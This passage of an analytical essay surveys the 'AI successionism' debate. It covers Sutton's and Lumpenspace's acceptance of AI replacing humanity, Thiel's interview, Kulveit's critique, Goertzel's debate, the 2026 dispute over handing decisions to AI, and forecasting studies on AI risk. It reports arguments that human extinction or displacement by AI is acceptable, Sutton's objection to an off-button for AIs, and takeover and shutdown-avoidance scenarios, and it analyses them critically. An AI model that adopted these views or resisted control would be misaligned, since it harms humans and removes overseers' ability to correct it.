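Patel then compared developing AI to raising children. He said parents shouldn't plan for a son to be president and a daughter to run Intel, but they are right to give their children good values in case they do end up with power. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values. Patel didn't think so, but said parents can still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton was content with that, and added that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called a very important point.

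Sutton had just argued that succession will happen because nobody can stop it, and it is hard to see how it could also be voluntary. He may have meant that each person would decide separately whether to rely on AI or have their own mind augmented, and that succession would be the sum of billions of such choices. But a clerk who gets a brain implant because nobody without one can find work has little choice. If Sutton meant strictly that succession must be voluntary, then a succession that most people opposed would be wrong, and he would have a reason to resist it.

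### Does "inevitable" support "good"?

In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", Sutton said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession", as quoted in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Turing Post quotes him naming technologically enhanced humans, and then AIs, as our successors, and adding that this "need not be viewed as bad in any way". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summed up the talk as "Us THEN The Machines" in his newsletter, *Import AI 340* (2023). Sutton had already suggested in a 2015 talk that humans need not be the final form of intelligent life.

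The forecast and the judgement are closest together in Sutton's abstract for *The future of AI*, a talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles. He wrote that one can see AI as the universe's next big step, and an inevitable one, "in which case" people should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. He does not explain in that sentence why the judgement follows from the forecast.

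Every person's death is inevitable too. That is a reason to make a will, and perhaps to face dying calmly, but doctors still treat pneumonia, and few people are proud of being mortal. Inevitability can support acceptance by making resistance pointless, but pride also needs a reason to think that what is coming is good. Sutton argues in four steps that replacement is close to certain, but those steps don't address how bad it would be. The more convincing his forecast is, the more that question matters.

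Sutton doesn't need the inference, and he didn't make it on the podcast, where he said that the outcomes could be good or bad. A reviewer who was baffled by most of what he told Patel about language models readily agreed with him on this point, and objected only to treating AI dominance as the one option. In an earlier lecture in Singapore, though, Sutton had called AI inevitable and predicted that the outcome of its development would be an "unalloyed good".

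His confidence is partly political. He told the Singapore audience that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", and that such control would stifle cooperation, which he said is the source of everything good. He wanted to change the world that AIs live in, rather than the AIs themselves, so that they would naturally cooperate. He said that people who grow up where it isn't rational to cooperate don't cooperate. This is a sensible view of how people of roughly equal strength behave, but by his own fourth step the machines will end up with most of the resources and power, and it is unclear what they would then gain by cooperating with us.

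Sutton's plainest statement about value came in October 2025, in a Wall Street Journal essay by David Price, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length. Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton said that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. He said "I think it would be OK" if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

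That conditional acceptance covers extinction by force, which Sutton had seemed to rule out a month earlier when he said that change should be voluntary. His condition was "if it was really true", so an AI that merely announced that humans were in the way would not meet it. But he gave no test for what makes one universe better than another, and did not say who would apply one. From 2015 to 2025 he held that people may properly give way to machines. He qualified that view in response to Patel's questions but has not withdrawn it.

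### Peter Thiel hesitates

Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, and his interview with Douthat covers technological stagnation and political decay as well as AI. In the part that Complex reported, Thiel said that AI was better than the alternative, which was "nothing at all". Douthat brought up enthusiasts who hope that AI will let people transcend their mortal flesh, and who see it as a step towards a successor species or a merger of mind and machine. He then said to Thiel, "You would prefer the human race to endure." Thiel hesitated, and Douthat remarked that it was a long hesitation. Douthat asked again whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said "Yes."

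By the end of the month the pause had become a joke, partly because Thiel had talked at length about the Antichrist in the same interview. According to Know Your Meme's *What's With All The Memes About Peter Thiel Being The 'Antichrist'?* (2025), he looked as if he was trying to choose his words carefully. Alternatively, he may have found the question ambiguous. Douthat had just mentioned merging with machines, and Thiel may not have known whether merged people would count as the human race enduring.

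A calculation with invented numbers shows why the pause is weak evidence that Thiel would be content with human extinction. It assumes that 5% of investors with his interests would be, and that 80% of those would hesitate at Douthat's question. It also assumes that 40% of the others would hesitate, because the question is odd for a podcast and they are thinking about how the clip will look. The pause then raises the chance that the speaker is content with extinction from 5% to about 9.5%. But Thiel goes on to say yes. If 60% of the first group would say that, and 99% of the second, the chance drops to about 6%, close to where it began.

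Thiel's pause would be stronger evidence if few other people would have paused. Many viewers evidently felt that no decent person would. That is a fair reaction to a question like "Do you love your children?", but Douthat had just been talking about what humans might turn into. In Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love*, a critic who watched the whole hour found it deeply disturbing but granted that Thiel had said nothing overtly monstrous. The critic objected to how a man of such wealth and influence treated the largest questions about human existence.

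Thiel's statement fits none of the five kinds. He said that humans should survive, but his "Yes" leaves open what he would count as survival. If people alive today themselves merged with machines, that would be closer to very ambitious medicine than to displacement. But Sutton counts "augmented humans" among the successors, so in his terms even that would be succession.

### "Successionist" becomes a label

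Sutton used the word "succession" in 2023, and critics turned it into "successionism", a name they credit to the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Price called people with this view the "Cheerful Apocalyptics" and described their position as niche but held by influential people. He included Larry Page because of Tegmark's story about the party, which Slashdot's version moves from 2015 to 2017. He also spoke to Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft. Lanier said that AI researchers talk at dinners and parties as if favouring people over AI were a "reprehensible mind virus". He said few people believe this, but they hold positions of great influence. Lanier is well placed to know, but he names nobody in the published extracts, so readers cannot check who they are or whether they meant it.

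The story grew as others picked it up. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* relied on Price's interviews, but nobody he quotes expresses the hope in the title, and Sutton had been openly giving his view in public lectures for years. Landymore also concedes that Sutton doesn't run a big technology company or design its models. Daniel Faggella, the "worthy successor" advocate, comes closest to enthusiasm. He told Price that the permanent home of all moral value would not be "opposable thumbs". On Vox's podcast The Gray Area, Sean Illing and the writer Sigal Samuel discussed "AI successionism" as a growing movement that regards AI as humanity's rightful successor.

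Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, online by late October 2025, sets aside whether the replacement of humanity is noble or destined and tries to explain why people come to believe it. Kulveit argues that AI progress is painful to think about, and that ideologies of this kind relieve the pain. People who build AI know the arguments that it may be disastrous, but they also want to be the heroes of their own lives. Others grieve that they may become obsolete, fear being on the wrong side of history, or have learned from two centuries of growth that technology makes life better. Kulveit expects people to assemble such ideologies from existing ideas, including contempt for humans, the comparison with racism, AIs as our children, and inevitability.

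Kulveit quotes Faggella, Moravec, Sutton and Verdon's 2022 text for these ingredients. He also quotes Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", where Andreessen writes that people "will always be the masters of technology". That view is close to the reverse of successionism, and Kulveit uses the line as an example of a taste for conquest that successionists could borrow. This use is defensible, but a hurried reader could easily think that Andreessen wants machines to take over.

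Commenters under *The Memetics of AI Successionism* raised a more basic objection, that explaining why people find an idea comforting doesn't show that the idea is false. They said fear of AI could be explained the same way, since it may appeal to people by making them feel they know an important secret. Kulveit replied that ethics is hard enough that a clever person can find impressive reasons for nearly any position, so people without philosophical training tend to end up with views that suit them. He said that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes, and accepted that belief in AI doom is a strange case too.

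The commenters are right about the logic. Kulveit's theory is useful mainly as a warning about popularity. If an idea would spread among AI engineers whether or not it was true, its spread among them is very weak evidence that it is true. The theory also explains the spread of successionism better than its origin. Moravec published in 1988, and Sutton was speaking this way in 2015, when hardly anyone was under pressure to justify building something that might soon replace them.

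In an appendix, Kulveit also argues against the view itself. He says that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that the main ways to bring about a succession against their wishes are force and trickery. He also accuses successionists of a bait and switch, in which they start with the modest claim that some form of succession may one day happen and even be desirable, then switch to the claim that whatever form arrives by default will be good. Sutton's "in which case" is open to that charge. Kulveit doesn't reject the modest claim. He allows that a wiser future humanity might choose to hand over to a successor, but asks that people improve themselves first and not decide now.

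This makes the label hard to apply fairly. On a broad definition, a successionist is anyone who could accept good successors under some conditions, which includes many people who fear AI and want to stop its development. Faggella's defenders complain about this. One argues that the "worthy successor" question is about what kind of process should govern the future, and doesn't assume that AIs will replace people. Verdon's supporters could point to his promise of a larger human population. Page has never confirmed the words that made him the standard example of a successionist.

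Critics could answer that people seldom accept an unflattering label, even when they hold the view it describes. That is true, so it is better to judge speakers by what they say about particular cases. Someone might welcome AIs running governments while people live well under them, but be appalled by a world with no people, so it helps to ask about the two separately. Sutton has given a conditional answer to the second question, which is the harder one. Thiel was asked only whether humans should survive, and he said yes.

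## 2026: debates that put the value question first

In most of the earlier debates, the question of whether replacing humans would be bad came up late or by accident. "Is it GOOD for AI to replace us?", an hour-long episode of Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates!*, made it the title question. Play Podcasts' episode list dates the episode to 7 May 2026. Within seven minutes, Shapira's guest had given a probability that humans would be replaced and said that this was fine.

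### A P(doom) in two parts

The guest writes online as Lumpenspace. He studied mathematics and linguistics in Italy, worked in finance and had recently run a pop-up AI research lab in San Francisco. In the transcript of *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Shapira guesses that he sides with Beff Jezos. Lumpenspace says he is on "Team Intelligence" and cares a lot about intelligence and evolution, but not much about thermodynamics, the basis of e/acc's founding text. He says directly that he wants more intelligence in the world, so he does not need to derive this wish from physics.

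Shapira then gave his own P(doom), about 50% by 2050. By doom he meant that everyone would be dead and the future would be bad. When he asked for his guest's number, Lumpenspace said it depended on what doom meant. The chance was "close to zero" if it meant that nothing of value existed in the universe, but "might be close to 30 maybe" if it meant that no biological humans existed.

His two answers address whether people are still there in the future and whether that future has any value. Together, they imply the 70% below.

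| | The future has value | The future is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological humans survive** | Lumpenspace: about 70% | Lumpenspace: close to zero |
| **No biological humans** | Lumpenspace: about 30% | Lumpenspace: close to zero. Shapira: about 50% by 2050 |

Lumpenspace thinks the end of biological humanity is a serious possibility and isn't worried about it. Readers couldn't infer both views from either of his two numbers alone.

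Shapira's single number covers only the bottom right of the table, so we can't infer from it how likely he considers a good future without humans. He explained a minute later that he does think such a future is possible.

Lumpenspace would not say that people would be eliminated. "I just think they will be superseded," he said. He expected this to take two generations at most, and agreed with Shapira that it might happen by 2100. That is too soon for humans to disappear just because people stop having children, since more than half of the babies born in 2026 can expect to live to 74, the age they would reach in 2100. For no biological humans to be left by then, billions of people would have to die early or move out of their bodies into some other form. Many people who would hate the first might consider the second. Shapira didn't ask which Lumpenspace had in mind.

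When Shapira pressed for a date, Lumpenspace said, "I have no idea. I hope not too late." He would therefore like replacement to come soon, which goes further than being fine with it. He explained that very few of the things he values about humanity are things people share with monkeys. That is an odd place to draw the line, because monkeys are attached to their mothers and play with their friends, and Leahy had based his whole case against Bach and Hotz on attachments of that sort.

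### Two people who would accept successors

Shapira called himself a transhumanist and said he could imagine a good future with no biological humans, populated by uploaded people or other digital successors. He was open in principle to what Faggella calls a worthy successor, and didn't need his descendants to carry his genes. But he complained that people who talk this way, including Hanson, soon end up endorsing whatever conquers everything in the next ten or twenty years, even if it has as little value as a cancer.

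So both speakers accepted displacement conditionally. Lumpenspace separated Shapira's complaint into two thoughts, one about being content with whatever comes to dominate and the other about the winner resembling a cancer. He disputed the second. He said he did not believe in the orthogonality thesis because the more intelligent a creature is, the more it wants to become more intelligent. As an example, he said a person is far keener to improve their own abilities than an ant, a mouse or a cat is. He also argued that whoever understands the world best gains an unbeatable competitive advantage.

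Later, Shapira summed up Lumpenspace's view as the belief that any intelligent successor is automatically a worthy one. Lumpenspace replied that he didn't care whether it was a successor at all. He cared that the universe would not be devoid of value. Hanson's case depends on AIs being our descendants, so anyone who doubts that kinship can reject it. Lumpenspace's view doesn't require kinship, so he would presumably also be satisfied if a sufficiently intelligent alien took over.

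### What an Australopithecus would have wanted

Shapira suggested that Lumpenspace believed "the arc of intelligence bends toward morality". Lumpenspace rejected this, saying he didn't know what morality a superintelligence would have. He said it might fill the universe with things that people could not understand or would find horrible, but that these things would not be boring. He argued that an Australopithecus, a small-brained ape that walked upright in Africa a few million years ago, would have been terrified by a photograph of a modern city or a museum. He was very happy that these creatures "didn't manage to align us", because he thought the world would otherwise have more murder and no art.

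Shapira asked Lumpenspace whether it would ultimately be fine to have an AI that might kill all humans, perhaps gruesomely, but had interesting purposes of its own. Lumpenspace said that our ancestors' goals now seem brutal, and that it would be mean to hobble something capable of greater beauty just because we want to understand it. Shapira asked again whether the outcome would be fine even though we would think it bad, because past humans would have thought the same of us. "Yes. Yeah. I do think it's fine," Lumpenspace said.

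That is the plainest statement in the debate. Lumpenspace clearly accepted a future that people alive today would judge to be terrible, but he did not quite endorse mass killing. Shapira's second version left out the killing, which Lumpenspace had never addressed, and Lumpenspace ended the episode by telling listeners not to throw firebombs.

The Australopithecus argument is similar to the e/acc founders' point about ancestral species that might have feared their own offshoots. Both judge the outcome by whether the winners are glad to have won. But a machine that had covered the Earth in paperclips would also be glad that humans had failed to align it. Any successor that likes its own existence would share Lumpenspace's gladness, so we can't use it to decide which successors are worth having.

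The comparison also leaves out a large difference in speed, as Hanson's comparison of AIs with changing human generations did. Roughly a hundred thousand generations separate Australopithecus from modern people, and Lumpenspace expects the next replacement within two generations. An Australopithecus would have had a strong reason to resist modern humans who arrived and took its valley in a single afternoon, whatever they later achieved.

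### How many of the dead would approve of us?

Shapira agreed that moral standards should be allowed to bend. Many past societies, and some present ones, would be appalled that gay people can marry and be respected. But he thought that if you could describe all of modern life to everyone who has ever lived, including the parts their culture would frown on, at least 20% would say we were looking after the future pretty well. He wanted our successors to pass a similar test with us. He objected that Lumpenspace let morality "bend too much and snap".

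The 20% figure is a guess, and Lumpenspace thought most people would be horrified. Both could be right, since the test requires only one person in five to approve. That is a surprisingly lenient standard for somebody as worried as Shapira. If a fifth of people alive today liked the idea of a world of inventive, affectionate machines with no humans in it, that world would pass. A universe of paperclips would fail, since hardly anybody would approve of it however fully it was described. The test therefore separates good successors from bad ones, but it wouldn't protect humanity from being replaced by successors that a large minority admired.

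Lumpenspace asked why the jury should consist of humans. He argued that if a superintelligence would be to us as we are to ants, as people who worry about AI say, the right comparison is with creatures from a million years ago or more. He proposed flying a pterosaur around San Francisco. Shapira replied that a pterosaur has no opinion about the future. He said humans have crossed a threshold of general reasoning and, unlike rats, can wonder what the world will be like in a hundred years.

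Lumpenspace called this "an incredible coincidence" and posed a dilemma. If people have already crossed the threshold that matters, a superintelligence can't be very far above them. If it is as far above them as they are above rats, their opinion of its projects matters about as much as a rat's opinion of a museum.

Shapira answered that people can be general reasoners and still be easily defeated by much better ones. This works if judging a result takes less ability than producing it, as it often does. Someone who could never beat a grandmaster can still see that they have been checkmated, and a diner can judge a meal without being able to cook. Still, some of what a superintelligence valued might be beyond our understanding, in which case we would have no more reason to think it wonderful than worthless. Lumpenspace was confident that it would be wonderful, so he needed some other evidence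 about what such minds would want.

### Boring goals

Shapira asked whether Lumpenspace would see much value in a universe filled with tiny paperclips. Lumpenspace replied, "Of course I don't, but that outcome will not happen." He said any intelligence able to overcome humanity would not do it, because "it's boring".

His answer showed that he does not approve of every possible winner, which had been unclear until then. He and Shapira agree that a paperclip universe would be a disaster, but they disagree about whether a powerful mind could want one. In Anna and Ben's notation, his *v* for such a takeover is 1, but he gives it almost no probability.

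He went on to defend the forecast in three different ways.

Lumpenspace first claimed that a highly intelligent mind with a single fixed goal can't exist. Shapira asked when a program that could plan for any goal would get bored and stop, since nobody had programmed boredom into it. Lumpenspace answered that such a single-minded machine wouldn't be very intelligent. He said that thermostats have fixed goals, but that somewhere around primates, or perhaps crows, animals begin to examine their goals and revise them. He thought that no creature with godlike abilities and the goals of an insect had ever existed or ever would. Shapira brought up Jiro, the Tokyo chef from the film *Jiro Dreams of Sushi*, as a capable person devoted to making perfect sushi. Lumpenspace thought that the cleverest people are less likely to devote themselves to one narrow pursuit, and could not imagine the mathematician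 John von Neumann trying to become the best in the world at sudoku.

The human example is weak evidence that clever machines will be curious, because evolution produced cleverness and curiosity together in people, and engineers may build one without the other. It is also weak evidence for the e/acc founders' claim that clever machines will be conscious.

About half an hour later he said that a system "can route to uninteresting goals", but that others that want intelligence will outcompete it. This replaces his argument that boring superintelligences are impossible with a forecast that they would lose to competitors. Shapira replied that a paperclip maker would want intelligence too, as a means. It would post clever guards at the edge of its territory, keep a research division to study rival aliens, and fill the middle with dull copies of itself.

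Competition may even favour Shapira's machine. Suppose that putting more than a fifth of a system's resources into research would slow its expansion. A paperclip maker that treats intelligence as a tool would stop there and use the rest to expand. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake might put half its resources into research, and it would fall behind. Lumpenspace's forecast holds if more intelligence is always worth the resources it takes, which he seems to believe. He later said that he didn't think instrumental and terminal goals were different things, because nature has always turned means into ends.

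In his closing statement he gave a third reason, that improving yourself changes what you want. His example was humans, whom evolution selected for having children and who now use condoms. People who fear AI often use the same example. It shows that a process can train a mind for one purpose and produce a mind that wants something else, but it doesn't show that the new goal will be interesting. And if self-improvement changes an AI's goals, the good intentions its developers give it may not last.

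### How much of the quarrel was left to settle by evidence

For nearly 36 of the 59 minutes, between the paperclip question and the closing statements, the two men talked almost entirely about what AI systems could or would do. They argued about whether evolution has sped up, how well weather can be predicted and whether invisible robots could kill everyone at once. Making their values explicit early did turn most of the rest of the debate into a factual dispute.

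Putting the value question first didn't make Shapira and Lumpenspace argue about the right facts, though. They spent ten minutes on Yudkowsky's scenario in which tiny robots spread unseen and kill everybody in the same second. Lumpenspace thought physics ruled this out, because the robots would need energy to travel and enough information to find every person on Earth, and a billion of them would overload the usable radio spectrum. Shapira dropped the claim that everybody would die in the same second and proposed the same week instead. He named the power of nanotechnology as one of their two possible cruxes.

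The argument about radio was not a crux for either of them by the usual definition, because losing it would not have changed either speaker's conclusion. Lumpenspace said repeatedly that these limits would not save humanity, and that it "can die in other ways". Shapira said that an AI could take control with 2026 technology, mostly by using the internet well and understanding human psychology.

The better candidate was Lumpenspace's own question, near the end, of whether a stupid objective can lock in before a more reflective system outcompetes it. If he came to think that half of all takeovers would end that way, his 30% chance of a takeover would imply about a 15% chance of a worthless future, up from about zero. He would then have a reason to want developers to slow down, even though his values hadn't changed. The opposite discovery would move Shapira less. If he became convinced that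 every winner would be interesting, he would no longer expect a worthless future, but he might still expect everyone to die, and an interesting successor would do little to make up for that.

Some disagreement about value also remained. Calling a goal interesting is a judgement, and Lumpenspace never said what makes a goal interesting apart from the intelligence of whoever has it. He might admire machines that spent a billion years improving their own ability to think and never used it for anything else, while Shapira might find them about as interesting as paperclips. The two men also didn't discuss how much the people now alive should count against a more interesting future. Throughout the debate, Lumpenspace accepted replacement on a condition he was almost sure would be met, and his hope that replacement would not come too late brought him close to endorsing it.

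### January: the old Extropians meet again

On 9 January 2026, the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ held an online panel with four people who had argued about the future on the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s: Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Max More, the futurist Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has worked on human extinction and the far future. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the recording, and its writer is openly on the pro-AI side.

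By that account, More warned about the risk of not using AI, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AGI might prevent it. Yudkowsky repeated that an AI might kill people without hating them, only to use their atoms for something else. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would count it a success if humanity survived, even if that took a conventional war. The others preferred to combine several imperfect safeguards, like stacked slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up.

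More's argument is about saving the lives of existing people, which Leahy also wanted. On this evidence, More and Yudkowsky differed over whether AGI would save those people or kill them, and More's enthusiasm does not make him a successionist.

The notes make it easy to mistake the writer's views for the panellists'. The writer also says that the future belongs to AGI and superintelligence, and that people should think of AIs as "our mind children", but these lines come from a section of personal commentary at the end and aren't attributed to any panellist. The account doesn't report any of the four saying whether a world without people would be acceptable. Since it is a short summary by a partisan, it is weak evidence of what they think either way.

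### May: the man who was no random draw, and the lottery ticket

Shapira announced on 1 May, in the livestream *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* (2026), that a challenger had paid for a debate with Yudkowsky. The challenger used the name 47fucb4r8c69323 (47F), and the show's episode list described Yudkowsky's opponent as a secret AI lab director. Shapira moderated the debate. A viewer later transcribed the recording with speech-to-text software and had an AI model comment on the transcript.

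According to that commentary, 47F began by forfeiting and spent most of the next fifty minutes demanding that Yudkowsky disown violence against AI researchers, which he did several times. 47F also argued that nobody should make confident predictions about the future because it is unpredictable. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can predict the winning lottery numbers, which is why you can be so confident that your ticket will lose. With six numbers drawn from 49, the chance of a win is about one in 14 million.

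The reply is sound if good outcomes are as rare among possible AIs as winning tickets are in the drum, and that depends on how developers choose and train the systems. The commentary includes no statement from either speaker that replacing humanity would be good or acceptable. They disagreed about rhetoric and confidence, and 47F's view of a world without people remains unknown.

Ben Goertzel disputed the assumption behind the lottery ticket in a debate with Shapira released on 19 May. Goertzel helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" and now leads SingularityNET, which builds decentralised AI. He knew Yudkowsky from the mailing lists of the 1990s, when both thought that humans might be to a superintelligence roughly what an amoeba is to a human.

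In Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel agrees with nearly all of his host's alarming claims about AI. He expects human-level AI by about 2029 and a far more capable system within six to twelve months after that. He thinks such a system could kill everyone, as could a much less intelligent one if someone connected it to the military's weapons. When asked for his P(doom), he says there is no rational way to estimate it and chooses π percent because he considers pi a very nice number.

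Goertzel called the orthogonality thesis "a very dishonest and misleading idea". Shapira then separated three claims. The weakest is that at least one possible AI combines great intelligence with distasteful values, a stronger one is that such AIs are common among all possible AIs, and the one that matters in practice is that people are going to build one. Goertzel said the weakest was probably true and that he wasn't sure about the second. He thought it was misleading to reason from random minds when nobody is building one. He said a random child wouldn't love him, but his own children aren't random because he raised them.

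Lumpenspace and Goertzel both attacked the orthogonality thesis on the same podcast in the same month, but they were worried about very different things. Goertzel had tried to prove that a nasty superintelligence would probably become compassionate, but hadn't been able to. He could argue mathematically only that an AI that starts out compassionate and has the right design stays compassionate as it rewrites itself. That argument applies to superintelligences and doesn't yet cover systems that are barely as clever as people. He therefore wants developers to build in care for "humans and other sentient beings" from the beginning, and fears that companies and governments chasing money and power won't do so.

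He would still speed up AI research if he could control its pace, because he expects his own group to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government, and thinks it would still be first if everyone went twice as fast. Few people outside his group would share this forecast. The rest of his case is about human welfare: he expects AGI to cure diseases and ageing, and thinks it may be the only way to stop humanity from destroying itself with other weapons. He never says in the two hours that it would be good or acceptable for machines to replace people. Shapira didn't ask him, so it is unclear how he would feel about a thriving future without humans. Judging by the transcript, his disagreement with Shapira is factual.

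### November: should people hand over decisions?

The heads of the largest AI companies joined the debate on 25 November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it.

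Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, distinguished between whether a handover to AI will happen and whether it should. He called the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus" and told Axios that it is extremely common in AI safety circles. "People don't always think it's good," he said. "Some people do." Someone who believes that people will lose control may be warning against it.

Two executives at rival companies opposed handing control to AI, though neither named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference that month, as Castro (2026) reported in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

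Mills supported the report by citing Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In February Amodei had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading laboratories and giving orders to human researchers, and described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

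Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI, and that it was absurd to suggest he did. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but thinks letting it carry out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is often desirable and will save many lives. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

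Amodei's denial and the report are mostly compatible. The phrase about free will came from the headline and from unnamed critics, who feared where handing over decisions would lead. The body of the story attributed to Amodei only the view that AI should make certain decisions. He rejected the phrase but kept the view about tasks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his previous remarks. Of those remarks, his idea about the economy fits his distinction worst, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He had offered that idea as one possibility, not as a plan.

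These statements are weak evidence of anyone's private values. Anthropic had gone public the week before, its shares had just dipped below their first-day price, and some AI leaders feared that talk of handovers would feed a public backlash. An executive in that position would promise human control whatever they believed.

### Giving up control and accepting extinction

Nobody in the November dispute said it would be acceptable for humanity to die out. People who support handing some decisions to AI usually give reasons that assume human lives matter. Road crashes, for example, kill about 1.2 million people a year, and if self-driving cars cut that number by 90%, refusing to use them would lead to more than a million avoidable deaths a year.

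Lumpenspace's remarks are about who exists, while the argument about cars is about who makes the decisions. People could survive without being in charge, as in Elon Musk's prediction that with superintelligence they will become "like pet Labradors", perhaps comfortable but not in control. They could also remain in full control until they destroyed themselves with a virus they had made.

Permanent rule by machines would still displace humans, even if they lived like contented pets, but letting a machine brake a car is far from that. However, many separate handovers, each justified because the machine does that job better, could together give machines control and leave people with no important decisions to make. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a similar outcome without any handover, in which within twenty years nobody understands finance, politics or science.

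Amodei's line can be thin in software, one of his own examples of a task. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times. Part of that work speeds up the development of the next model. Amodei said that people should keep meaningful supervision there, since systems that build their successors too freely could advance beyond anyone's ability to control them.

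Giving up control can also lead to extinction, and the likelihood of that is a factual question. A city that dislikes its driverless taxis can ban them, but if people hand over their armies, factories and power stations to AI systems they can no longer overrule, their survival depends on those systems' goals. Someone who thinks highly capable systems will reliably care about people can support this handover while valuing human life as much as anyone, but someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis and thinks alignment is unsolved will see it as a likely way for everyone to die.

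People can also object to a handover on grounds other than safety. Amodei wrote that people should never sacrifice "self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", and he had earlier accepted that people should sometimes stay in charge even where they make worse decisions. On that view, self-determination is valuable in itself, so people have a reason to govern themselves even if a machine would govern them better and never harm anyone.

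## What surveys and forecasting studies say about the source of the disagreement

Hosts pick debate guests who hold strong opinions and will defend them in public, so the debates can't show how common any view is. They also don't settle whether people who disagree about AI risk disagree mostly about facts or about values. Finding that out requires asking many people the same questions.

Even the audience for such events is unusual. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among the 1,321 who got that version was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event, asked nearly the same question before it began, gave an average of 50.5%. Some of the gap comes from small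 changes in wording and from two years of fast progress in AI, but much of it probably comes from who chooses to attend. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". The researchers it surveyed volunteered worries including misuse, misinformation and lost jobs, which hardly came up in the debates.

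### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The most thorough attempt to find the source of the disagreement took place in April and May 2023, shortly before Leahy debated Bach and Hotz. The Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which 22 participants with opposing views worked together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on the project.

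The organisers grouped participants by forecast. The eleven sceptics had taken part in an earlier forecasting tournament, where each gave AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events a year or two ahead, and two were relevant experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%, and found them largely through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

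For eight weeks the two groups read, argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Their forecasts changed very little. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the reaction of governments and the public, not to anything a sceptic had told them. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they failed to converge.

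The participants then looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. The best one for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Two participants, under the aliases Yael and Blake, show how this works:

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) |
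|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.2% |
| If testers find these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| If they don't | 19.4% | 0.196% |

If testers find the abilities, the two end up further apart, because Yael's estimate jumps and Blake's barely moves. If testers don't find them, Yael relaxes a little. Weighting both cases by how likely the pair thought they were, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. Some questions would make matters worse. Learning that several well-known alignment researchers had halved their estimates would greatly reassure the concerned group, but the median sceptic said it would make no difference.

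### What the forecasters still disagreed about

Much of the remaining disagreement was about the long run. Both groups expected AI to outdo people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% in the other group. They differed on how soon AI would surpass people at everything that matters, how often it would acquire goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

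The groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, of at least one of several very bad outcomes, such as extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in human well-being. The concerned group expected most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. Hotz had taken a view similar to the sceptics' in his debate with Yudkowsky.

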